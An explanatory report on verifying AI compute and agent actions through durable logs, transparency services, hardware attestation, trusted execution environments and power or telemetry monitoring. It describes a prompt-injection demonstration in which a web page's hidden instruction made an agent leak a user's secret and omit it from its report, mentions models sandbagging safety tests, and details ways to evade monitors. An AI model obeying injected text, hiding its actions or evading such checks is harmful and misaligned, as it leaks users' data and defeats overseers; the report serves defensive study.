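A crash can destroy a record before it reaches any log. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory before copying it to disk, and a power cut during that time erases it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) examines this problem in software that checks an AI request against a policy. If the software replies "allowed" before it has stored its decision, a crash can leave an action with no record. An operator could also cause a crash deliberately to lose a record.

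Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, returns a signed receipt with a field that states whether the record had reached storage when the software replied. In buffered mode the software replies after handing the record to the operating system, and marks the receipt as not durable. In the two synchronised modes it waits until the operating system reports that the data is on the disk. Beshane measured the cost on an Apple M4 Pro with four threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

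| Mode | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only, no record | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered record | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Synchronised, data only | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Synchronised, full | 16.0 ms | 244 |

Waiting for the disk cut the number of requests per second by a factor of more than 110. Adding threads didn't help, because the prototype numbers its records in strict order and handles one at a time. It processed about 243 synchronised requests a second with one, four or eight threads, while the median delay rose from 4 to 16 to 32 milliseconds.

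This overhead hardly matters for the June log, because a million job records in a month is about one every two and a half seconds. It would matter if the operator had to record every request to M. At ten requests per second on each chip, the 1,000 chips would produce 10,000 records a second, about 40 times what one synchronised log could handle. The operator could divide the work among many logs or write records to disk in batches, but Beshane did not test either.

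The customer also keeps the receipt. If the operator later denies that a decision exists, the customer can produce the receipt and demand the matching record with an inclusion proof. To support these proofs, the prototype groups stored records into Merkle trees and signs each root together with a hash of the previous statement. Sealing 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds. Beshane acknowledges that without an outside witness the signer could still keep two different histories, and that an administrator who replaces the code, keys and logs together would defeat the design.

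Beshane openly acknowledges that in an earlier version he promised zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a claim without revealing the data behind it, and performance that the released prototype did not reproduce. He removed the proof component because it had no connection to the policy decisions.

Sello has the same gap between reply and storage. Figuera recommends that a service answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background. This keeps the agent fast, but a crash can erase the receipt. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a compromise in which the software stores the decision in a queue before replying and signs it shortly afterwards. They treat the length of that delay as a security decision because someone could alter the record before it is signed.

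### Is the answer complete?

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log, but not that a reader has received every record they asked for. If the hospital requests all receipts for its agent and the log returns only ten of twenty, those ten will still pass every check.

Oswal and Cadeddu made a mistake of this kind in their own system. Customers can export records and verify them with an independent tool. Each export needs to state which period it covers and whether it includes every record from that period. If the software can't tell whether the export is complete, it must report "false" rather than a reassuring default. They write that they got this wrong and fixed it, but don't say how long the fault lasted or whether it affected any customer.

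They also had a verifier that checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. It was disconnected and so produced no errors, which it treated as a sign that it was working. A regulator could guard against this by occasionally sending the verifier a record with a deliberately broken signature and confirming that it raises an alarm. The system runs in a few private pilots, and the paper reports no measured results from them.

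A reader who wants a complete set can download the whole log, check the number of entries against the signed size and search the entries directly. This takes a lot of work, but the keeper cannot withhold a match. Alternatively, the reader can query several independent logs, if the services submitted their receipts to all of them. Figuera also points to signed search results, in which the keeper states that a list is complete up to a given log size, so that a false statement would be evidence against the keeper. Sello's first version has none of these built in.

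### The IETF's work on signed statements

The IETF has been standardising the common parts of these systems through its Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) working group. It published the design in June 2026 as RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues. An issuer signs a statement about a product, such as a list of the components in a piece of software. A transparency service checks the signature, applies its published admission rules, adds the statement to a log and returns a receipt. Anyone who trusts the service's key can check the receipt later without contacting the service.

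The design generalises Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. The log must be append-only, all readers must see the same sequence, and auditors must be able to repeat the admission checks. Implementers can choose how to meet these requirements, using trusted hardware, agreement among several machines or cryptographic evidence. The issuer can be the owner of the product or an outside auditor, so an operator could register its own statement that the chips ran only M and receive a valid receipt. The document states that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable".

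*COSE (CBOR Object Signing and Encryption) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2025) is the draft that defined the receipt format. The draft became RFC 9942 on 30 June 2026, according to slides from the July IETF meeting in Vienna (IETF, 2026). RFC 9995 followed on 13 July and lets an issuer sign the hash of a large or confidential file instead of the file itself.

Other parts were still in progress in late November. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page showed that the standard interface for submitting statements and fetching receipts was with the RFC editors. The IETF's steering group was due to consider a receipt format for one type of log on 17 December, and the working group had just adopted a draft for another type.

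The page also listed 39 related documents, about half with titles that mention AI or agents. Most are drafts by individuals, which anyone may submit and the IETF does not endorse. One draft, dated 2 November, directly concerns the June problem because it would bind the release of a model's weights to the machines that activate them. For now, an operator that wants to log agent actions has a standard envelope and receipt but no agreed description of what to put in the envelope.

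That lack of agreement caused practical trouble at a test event reported in Vienna. Seven parties tried to make their records work together, but each had its own rules for turning a record into the bytes to be hashed. One discovered "the hard way" that its hash covered the raw bytes of an identifier, not their written form. At the same meeting, Sokolov presented a test in which the log record was valid but the hardware report attached to it was stale. The IETF slides recommend keeping the verified record while rejecting the claim about the machine.

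### Missing events and false entries

Even a log with honest witnesses, durable storage and complete search results covers only what someone submits to it, so forty test chips that never send records would not appear. Making an action depend on its record can reduce such omissions. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that an agent should be unable to carry out certain high-risk actions on its own. It must first collect signed statements from independent sources, such as a testing service that confirms that new software passed. A separate hub then checks the statements, permits or refuses the action, and logs the decision. This works only for actions that the organisation has designated and that cannot be carried out without going through the hub.

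The same design does not prevent false entries. As Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges, the hub can verify that a source signed a statement but not that the statement is true. Software that logs M for every job would still produce 1,000,000 records with valid signatures and inclusion proofs, and every witness would co-sign the root. The log would still help the regulator, because the operator could not change its account later. If a former employee produced evidence that chip 212 ran another model on 9 June, the log would prove what the operator had claimed about that chip at the time.

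## What does hardware attestation prove?

Hardware attestation addresses false entries by giving the regulator evidence about the software that writes them. The chip signs this evidence with a key that the operator should be unable to extract.

### One attestation from start to finish

Preparation begins at the factory, where the manufacturer builds a private key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Suppose that at noon on 10 June the regulator's verifier checks one GPU in the operator's building. The exchange goes like this:

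1. The verifier sends a nonce. In a question on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer describes how the request travels. It goes through the driver, the program that lets the rest of the server use the GPU, to a small processor on the GPU itself.
2. The chip reports its software measurements. For an NVIDIA GPU these cover the driver and the firmware. A Trusted Platform Module folds each new hash into a running value: if the value so far is p and the next program has the hash m, the new value is H(p ‖ m). Like the head of a hash chain, the final value depends on every program loaded and on their order.
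3. The chip signs the software measurements together with the nonce.
4. The verifier traces the signature to the manufacturer. It checks the signature with the chip's public key, checks the chip's certificate against the manufacturer's, and asks whether the manufacturer has revoked either.
5. The verifier compares the software measurements with reference values, which describe the approved state. NVIDIA calls them "golden measurements" and publishes them in a signed file, so the verifier has to check that signature too.
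6. The verifier issues a result. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields, which include whether the nonce matched, the versions of the driver and firmware, and "success" or "fail" for the comparison.

Like Fleet Intelligence's result, this one does not identify the model. To cover the model, the operator has to run it in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. Chipmakers sell this as "confidential computing". On a modern server, the environment usually holds a virtual machine, which is an operating system and its programs running as if on a separate computer. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor hashes the virtual machine's initial contents. A program inside then hashes the model file and puts the result in a field that the chip's signed report leaves open for such data.

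The regulator therefore needs two reports, one about the main processor and one about the GPU. Intel describes an arrangement in which its service checks the TDX evidence and NVIDIA's service checks the GPU.

### What a passing report means

Suppose both reports pass. If the regulator trusts the parties behind the check, it can conclude that a genuine chip had loaded the approved code in the approved configuration, that this code had hashed a file identical to M, and that the chip signed the report after noon on 10 June. Several other conclusions don't follow:

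- The code is safe. A match means only that the code is the version on the approved list. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes attestation for agencies that use AI to help score grant applications. An applicant could establish that the declared model and scoring rules had processed the application, but not that the score was fair.
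- The chip's counters are right. A software measurement covers code, while a utilisation figure is a reading. Approved code could copy the figure into the signed report, which would stop the operator from changing it later, but a signature does not correct a faulty counter.
- No other machine did the work. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a customer's computer can check a genuine server and then send its data to a compromised one, as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports. They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. Attestation was designed to identify software, and it doesn't reliably identify the machine at the other end.

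The report also provides little evidence of what ran during the rest of June. The operator could shut down the virtual machine at one o'clock, run another model in an ordinary program, and restart the approved model before the next check.

Unannounced checks make it risky for an operator to switch models temporarily. Suppose the verifier contacts each chip once a day at a random time and requires an answer before the server could restart. If a chip ran another model for 36 hours in June, or 5 per cent of the month, and the operator spread those hours evenly across the days, the probability that at least one of the 30 checks would catch it is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. Spreading the hours unevenly would make detection more likely.

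It is better for the approved program to refuse every model except M. A passing report then covers the whole period since the program started, if the program works as intended and has stayed in control of the chip. A Trusted Platform Module helps check the second condition, because its signed reports include a count of restarts. If the count is the same on 10 and 11 June, the server did not restart between the two reports.

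Failed reports need interpretation too. The Trusted Computing Group, which writes the specifications for the Trusted Platform Module, points out in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that one mistaken failure could condemn hardware worth millions. It wants nearly all failures to reflect genuine problems. If a bug caused one in a hundred reports from compliant chips to fail, the regulator would see about ten false failures a day among the 1,000 chips and could miss a real failure from a chip running a forbidden model.

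### Joining the report to an agent's actions

An attestation report about a server doesn't record what an agent did there. Sokolov proposes joining the report to the signed record of the agent's action, which he calls an action evidence package.

The hospital's purchasing agent runs on the operator's chips. When it places an order, the software hashes the recorded outcome and passes the hash to the security chip with the verifier's nonce. The chip includes both in what it signs. The package stores an identifier and a hash of the attestation result, so a reviewer can trace the order to the state of the machine that recorded it. A busy agent might need too many nonces. Sokolov would also accept timestamps or a value that changes at set intervals.

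The reviewer gets two separate verdicts. The package and the hospital's policy determine whether the action is Authorised, Unauthorised or Indeterminate. The hardware report determines whether the machine is Attested (it matches the reference values), Contested (it doesn't) or Expired (the evidence is too old). The most worrying of the nine combinations is an Authorised action on a Contested machine. Sokolov compares it to a flight where the crew's logbook shows nothing wrong but the data from the sealed flight recorder doesn't match it. His experiment with an emulated chip produced only three of the nine combinations, because every action was Authorised.

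Chipmakers and other engineers had already tied application data to signed reports, as Sokolov acknowledges, and his contribution is to apply the technique to records of agents' actions. The signed report can tie an outcome to a machine in a known state, but a reviewer can't confirm the outcome by running M again on the same input. Models often choose their words partly at random, so the second run may give a different answer, even on better hardware.

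### Safety tests in a sealed environment

For June, the regulator also needs some basis for having approved M. A developer may not want to give an auditor its model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and the auditor may not want to give the developer its test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) puts both the weights and the questions inside a trusted execution environment.

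The environment starts from a published image, generates an encryption key pair, and produces an attestation that covers the image and the public key. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation, then encrypt their files so only this environment can read them. The audit code runs the model on the questions and releases a single overall result. The environment signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the audit code and the questions, then publishes the statement in a transparency log.

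When customers later use the model, another environment loads a file only if its hash matches that of the audited model. It signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result. A regulator with such a record for M could compare the record's hash with the one in the June reports.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors and couldn't use a GPU. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. To make it fit, they stored each weight in four bits instead of 16. The costs were high:

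| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues summarise the overhead as 2.2 times the cost of a processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU. But the second figure compares a processor without an enclave with a GPU, and their prices imply that the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of that difference comes from working without a GPU. They expected a version on GPUs with confidential computing to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference.

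Compression also affected the result. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the 16-bit version on the GPU, partly because the two set-ups could handle different amounts of text. The design includes a signed statement that one file is a compressed copy of another, but the score applies only to the copy. If the operator runs the full version of M, the regulator has to accept the score as an approximation.

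A genuine score can still mislead if the questions are poor or the model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. The design solves a narrower problem that an ordinary audit report leaves open, by preventing anyone from altering the result or attaching it to a different model.

### Recording data before it leaves

Trusted execution environments can also control what an agent sends out. Some AI services run a customer's prompts in such an environment so that the provider can't read them. But an agent that searches the web or calls other software has to send some of that information outside. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, November 2026) presents a system called CORDE, whose rule is "Confine or Declare". A customer's data stays inside unless the service first records exactly what it will send, to whom and why. The data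 leaves only after a ledger in a separate trusted execution environment has stored and confirmed the record.

The provider could still run two copies of the ledger, record disclosures in one and show customers the other. Both copies would pass attestation because both run the approved software. CORDE therefore has each ledger create its own signing key. Before sending any data, the customer checks which ledger the service is tied to, and later accepts only records signed with that ledger's key. The ledger also numbers each customer's records and signs the latest number, so a customer who receives 19 records when the latest number is 20 knows that one is missing. This solves Sello's problem of incomplete answers, but it relies on trusted hardware instead of the outside witnesses that a public log uses.

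In a demonstration, a user gave an agent a secret, told it not to send the secret to outside services, and later asked for a café's opening hours. A hidden instruction on the café's web page made the agent send the secret to another address. The agent reported the opening hours but didn't mention sending the secret. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but the ledger held the whole outgoing request, so the user was able to find the leak afterwards.

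Shiina and colleagues tested an agent with and without the ledger, using a model on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, on 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates services such as Amazon and Spotify. The ledger raised the average time from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44 per cent. Both versions of the test ran in a trusted execution environment, so this increase doesn't include any time added by confidential computing. The researchers also recorded the agent's 13,402 requests separately at the receiving end, and each matched one record in the ledger. The agent completed only 13 per cent of the tasks with or without the ledger, and the researchers attribute the failures to the model and the agent's configuration.

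The guarantee depends on several things besides the chip. Users have to review the code or trust an auditor who has, and the researchers' own code-checking tool covers only part of it. The guarantee also depends on the provider avoiding any trick that leaves visible evidence, such as recording data in a form that only the provider can read. If enough of the ledger's machines crash at once, the records become unreadable. The customer would then get an error and could not tell from it whether the cause was an accident or the provider's choice.

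### A second processor to watch the first

All these designs let an operator prove what it ran in the approved environment, but the same hardware can run other software outside it. *Part II* of a three-part study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip. The processor would monitor how the chip is used, check that use against agreed rules, and sign a certificate of compliance without revealing the model. A sealed enclosure would protect the chip and the processor from tampering. For the June claim, the rule might be that the chip runs only files with M's hash.

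A separate processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, so outsiders could inspect its whole design. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design and scanning randomly chosen units to confirm that the factory followed it. They also suggest fitting three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority result. Changes to the rules would need approval from parties named in advance, so the operator could not quietly relax the rules.

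The guarantee processor needs to monitor the AI chip's work closely. In the design that Petrie and Aarne consider most robust, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, so it doesn't have to rely on the chip's own reports. The processor might also repeat a small sample of the calculations. An NVIDIA Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so repeating the work of one would take roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

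Building the processor into new chips would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, when the two wrote, older chips would remain useful for that work until at least late 2028. Replacing the network card, which carries data between servers, could be faster because another company can make it.

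The enclosure may be the harder part. A seal that shows tampering would be enough to check past use, but a promise about future use would need an enclosure that disables the chip when someone opens it. Petrie and Aarne found only four products with the top rating under the United States government's FIPS 140 standard for such devices, all from IBM or Private Machines. These products protect small security processors, and a version for AI chips would have to let out far more heat. The whole scheme is a proposal, and the prototype Petrie and Aarne mention measures only power.

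### Whom the regulator still has to trust

Even a flawless attestation leaves the regulator dependent on three parties:

- The manufacturer certifies the chips' keys. If it certified a key held in ordinary software, whoever had that key could sign any report and the verifier would accept it. For its GPUs, NVIDIA fills the other roles too, down to running the service that lists revoked certificates.
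- The publisher of the reference values decides what counts as approved. If someone adds a malicious version to the list, a server running it will pass. CORDE's designers leave open how users establish that the expected values belong to trustworthy code.
- Whoever has physical access can tamper with the hardware, and in June that is the operator.

The regulator can reduce its dependence on the second party. The Trusted Computing Group suggests either auditing each software version thoroughly once and letting all customers use the result, or publishing the software with a transparency log so that anyone can inspect it. The log stops an operator from running a bad version and later hiding that it existed, but it doesn't ensure that anyone inspects the software.

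Dependence on the manufacturer is harder to reduce. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each relying party can choose which manufacturer's signature to trust. This makes the result more credible, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's chip could expose the model and the questions.

### When the cloud company makes the chip

An operator that rents out servers with NVIDIA or Intel chips would need the manufacturer's help, or a successful attack on the hardware, to forge a report. The Trusted Computing Group notes that collusion is less likely when the operator and the manufacturer are different companies, but also that cloud companies increasingly make their own chips. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, for example, Amazon made the hardware, signed the attestation and ran the servers.

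Suppose the operator in June had designed its 1,000 chips. Its factory partner would install the keys on its instructions, and its engineers would publish the reference values. The attestation would still protect the regulator against an outside intruder or a dishonest technician who couldn't reach the certification keys. If the company itself were dishonest, the attestation would be only its own signed report. The Trusted Computing Group writes that customers can still use a serial number to confirm that they got the machine they were promised, but that depends on the operator reporting the number accurately. If a government forced the operator to install compromised software, a hash that no outsider could match to inspected code would be useless.

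Publishing the approved software reduces the need to trust the manufacturer but doesn't remove it. Shiina and colleagues give the example of Apple, which lists the approved software for its Private Cloud Compute service in a transparency log. The service handles AI requests from iPhones and other devices, and Apple designs both the chips and the servers it runs on. Outsiders can look for malicious code in the listed software, but they still depend on Apple to certify only genuine chips. To remove that dependence, the regulator would need someone else to supervise the installation of keys, or a second component made by another company, such as a guarantee processor.

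### Physical access and the vendors' replies

SecurityWeek reported that in 2025 researchers with physical access to servers broke attestation on current Intel and AMD processors, and with it the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs that depend on those processors. AMD said it had no plans to fix this because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP, according to The Hacker News (2025). The same article reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. Intel (2025) said the work did not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope.

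The companies respond differently to flaws that an attacker can exploit through software alone. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed such a flaw, which let a dishonest cloud company forge AMD attestation reports. AMD acknowledged it as a vulnerability and issued firmware updates for three generations of processors (Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). A regulator can therefore require the corrected firmware in its reference values, and should be wary of reports from before the correction.

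No similar correction exists for the physical attacks. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* reported another physical attack, DDRop. The attacker needs control of the server's software, brief physical access, and equipment that costs less than $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. DDRop allowed forged attestations on Intel's TDX and had a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP. The researchers said a simple software patch was not feasible, and both companies again placed the attack outside their threat models, the lists of attacks that a product is meant to resist.

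That position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers. It is much less useful to the regulator, who is checking the operator's claim. The operator controls the software on all 1,000 chips and has physical access to them throughout June, so the vendors do not promise protection against the operator.

The regulator can make physical attacks harder to carry out unnoticed. If it keeps a list of the 1,000 chips' public keys and accepts no others, the operator can't use one compromised chip to answer for the rest. In a 2025 talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposed combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and access records that outsiders could check across a whole data centre. He said much of the technology existed but the standards did not, and without precise standards a government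 can't require such a system or write it into a treaty.

Petrie and Aarne think that confidential computing may be secure enough for regulation within one country, where an operator would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. They think it is probably insecure against a sophisticated opponent with unrestricted physical access. A treaty partner would face such an opponent if a foreign government supported the operator. In that case, they would combine confidential computing with tamper evidence, intelligence gathering and additional sensors until more trustworthy hardware is available.

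## What can be measured without trusting the chips' own reports?

A working chip draws current, gives off heat and takes time to finish each task. The operator can't switch these effects off, so an outsider might learn something from them about what the chips did in June, even if every signature from the chips were forged. The chips also measure some of these effects, and their readings are much easier to collect than outside measurements.

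### Readings from the chip itself

NVIDIA's GPUs report nine basic counters through a software library called NVML. These cover how busy the processor and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and received from the rest of the server. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read them once a second to distinguish training, which adjusts a model's weights, from inference, which runs a finished model. Collecting the counters didn't measurably slow the GPU or require access to the weights. A detailed profiling tool would have made the same work take 13 to 54 times as long.

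*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that the method was 98.2 per cent accurate on average. Its accuracy fell to 42.6 per cent when the operator used the hardest disguise, training only a small set of added weights and mixing those updates into ordinary inference.

The operator's own software reads the counters, though, so the operator doesn't need to disguise what a chip is running. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator could report values it never measured, or replay old ones. On 9 June it could save an hour of readings while a chip ran M, then send them to the regulator while the chip ran something else. A better detection program wouldn't help, because the readings really would have come from M.

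The counters are still useful for research. One proposal is for publicly funded computing clusters to publish their readings, each labelled with the job that produced it, so that researchers can test detection methods against a shared baseline. AI companies probably won't publish such labels, and most academics don't have large enough machines. One candidate is Alps, a Swiss cluster with more than 10,000 GPUs, which researchers used to develop the open model Apertus. The model's weights and training data are already public, so there is less to keep secret. However, the clusters that volunteer would be the ones nobody suspects, so their data would show what ordinary training looks like but not what an operator does to hide it.

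### Puzzles with a time limit

A verifier can avoid the counters by giving the chip a puzzle and timing the answer on its own clock. If the chip is busy with other work, the answer should come later. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested this idea for cases where the verifier trusts neither the server nor the GPU. They set four puzzles:

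- Hash search. The GPU tries inputs until it finds one whose hash is below a target. If one input in 10,000 works, it needs 10,000 tries on average, so the verifier can make the puzzle harder by lowering the target.
- Repeated squaring. The GPU squares a large number over and over. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra processors can't speed up the chain.
- Matrix multiplication. The GPU multiplies matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. This occupies its tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in language models.
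- Memory test. The verifier first has the GPU store 60 gigabytes of random data in its own memory. At unpredictable moments it sends a nonce, and the GPU has to return a hash that depends on the nonce and the stored data.

The researchers ran the hash search and the squaring on a T4, an older and smaller GPU, and the other two puzzles on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip. On the T4, the hash search slowed moderately when a language model with 1.1 billion parameters ran alongside it, and more with a 7-billion-parameter model. Squaring times also changed when language models were running, but they varied much less than the search times, which depend on luck. On the H100, larger models delayed the matrix puzzle more.

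The memory test gave the clearest result. The GPU took over 350 milliseconds longer to answer when the random data was in the server's main memory than when it was in the GPU's own. A model with 72 billion parameters took up so much space that some of the data no longer fit in the GPU, which visibly delayed the responses.

Running any of the first three puzzles continuously used noticeable extra power and took resources from the legitimate model. The memory test used almost no extra power because it ran only at random intervals of up to two minutes, but it occupied 60 gigabytes all the time. The test might be useful for checking a claim that a chip is idle, because it leaves little room for a large model. It is less suitable for June, when the chips need their memory to run M.

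Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as "heuristic indicators of usage, rather than full adversarial resistance or proofs". They didn't set formal thresholds or calculate how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss real use. The operator could also pass a puzzle to a spare GPU. The researchers propose a check, but it can identify only the type of GPU, not the individual unit, so an idle H100 could solve the puzzle in place of a busy one. Even if the operator doesn't do this, a late answer shows only that something was using the chip, and another model of M's size would probably cause about the same delay.

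### A current sensor on each chip

Electrical measurements can be more specific. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the cables that supply power to an NVIDIA H200 GPU. The probe, which the auditor would own, senses changes in the current. They made 930 five-second recordings, taking 10 million readings a second, while the GPU ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data.

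Training stands out because each step ends with an update to the weights, which is limited by how fast the chip can move data and so draws less current than the calculations around it. The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. When given examples of three disguises, the program detected the fourth at least 99 per cent of the time in three of the four cases. The exception was again the mixture of small updates and inference, which it detected 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to check for the brief dip in current during updates raised this to at least 98 per cent.

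A regulator checking June, by contrast, knows what the chips should be doing and wants to detect anything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this approach on an H200. His program learned only from recordings of the supply current during declared work, which was idling and two phases of inference (reading a prompt and generating an answer). It then flagged any current that looked different, including at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, some of it hidden in five ways. In a continuous test it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

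The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce about 80,000 false alarms in June. A single alarm is too little evidence to estimate the rate reliably, but even a much lower rate would produce more alarms than the regulator could investigate individually.

The recordings of declared work, called the reference, are another weak point because the operator controls the chip while the verifier makes them. A separate set of recordings determines how unusual the current must be before the program raises an alarm. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 in this set, the alarm threshold rose, and the program missed every window of the best-hidden training run without raising more alarms on declared work. A regulator would therefore have to supervise the recording of the declared work, and later run some known forbidden work to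 check that the alarm still goes off. This test work should closely resemble the declared work, because the program still caught undisguised training after the threshold rose.

The recordings also need to cover several days. When the reference came from about four minutes of one day's inference, a simpler version of the check flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days.

An alarm means only that the current didn't look like what the declared work would produce. Kimpson's program also raised alarms on ordinary scientific calculations, and its scores couldn't distinguish those calculations from training. He used one GPU and one small model of 168 million parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether the program would detect the operator replacing M with another model.

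### One meter for the whole site

One sensor per chip would be costly for a large operator. Baker and colleagues estimate that covering every data-centre AI chip would take millions of devices, and suggest one per server rack if the verifier can accept larger errors. If the operator in June had 72 chips in each rack, it would need 14 rack meters instead of 1,000 chip sensors. A single meter on the site's power supply would be simpler still, but it would also measure the power used by fans, pumps, lights and other server equipment.

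Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that computing equipment uses about 1.74 times as much power as the AI chips inside it, and that the whole site at its peak uses 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as the computing equipment. The whole site therefore uses 2.1 to 2.4 times as much power as the chips, so the chips account for less than half of what the meter measures. Suppose the 1,000 chips draw one kilowatt each and the whole site draws 2,400 kilowatts, which leaves 1,400 for everything else. If the regulator's estimate of that 1,400 is off by 5 per cent, the error is 70 kilowatts, as much as 70 chips use.

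Even a perfect reading of the chips' power would not give a precise amount of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain that the energy per operation depends on the numbers the chip multiplies, the format it stores them in and the voltage. The operator controls all of these. It can run the declared work cheaply and spend the saved energy on hidden work. The most hidden work that the energy reading would allow is

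H = ((a − b)D + E) / c

where D is the number of declared operations, a and b are the most and the least energy that each could plausibly take, E is the uncertainty about energy used for anything other than computing, and c is the least energy that a hidden operation could take. Suppose a declared operation takes between 8 and 10 units of energy and a hidden one takes at least 5. The operator saves 2 units on each declared operation, so it can hide two operations for every five it declares, even if E is zero. The operator can make E larger by turning down fans or changing how the chips idle, so the regulator can't simply subtract a fixed allowance. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

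Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. In the worst case, the reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work in a more compact number format can run twice as fast as the declared work. This limit assumes that every uncertainty favours the operator at once, which may not be possible in practice. But the researchers constructed a schedule that could still hide 0.41 of capacity, which for the 1,000 chips would equal the full output of 410. With the tightest restrictions they considered, which include re-running the declared work under the same conditions, the limit fell to 0.059, or the output of 59 chips. The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place, which a power meter can't confirm.

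A site meter may be better at detecting the rhythm of training than at measuring the amount of computing. When many GPUs train a model together, they calculate for a while, then exchange results and use less power, repeating this cycle about once a second. The cycle drifts because every step waits for the slowest GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, if the meter took at least two readings a second.

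Extreme variation in the amount of work per step was the only one of eight techniques that hid the rhythm. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a day. In small training experiments, hiding the rhythm also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

This is encouraging for a treaty about large training runs, but the researchers had no measurements from a real site. Power supplies and energy storage between the chips and the meter can weaken the rhythm, and other work with a similar cycle can trigger a false alarm. In the simulated site with several jobs, the main run accounted for 90 per cent of peak computing power. The results therefore don't show that a site meter would detect training on 50 of the 1,000 chips.

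### Estimating a site from its cooling equipment

Satellite images can provide a rough estimate without access to the site. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and most large AI data centres have cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI looks for this equipment together with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which help distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Analysts then count the cooling units and their fans and measure their size. Epoch AI estimates cooling capacity from these features, using a statistical model it built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.

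The analysts divide the cooling capacity by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get the power of the computing equipment. They then divide that power by the amount each chip and its share of the server would use to estimate the number of chips. They often have to infer the type of chip from what the company was buying about three months earlier.

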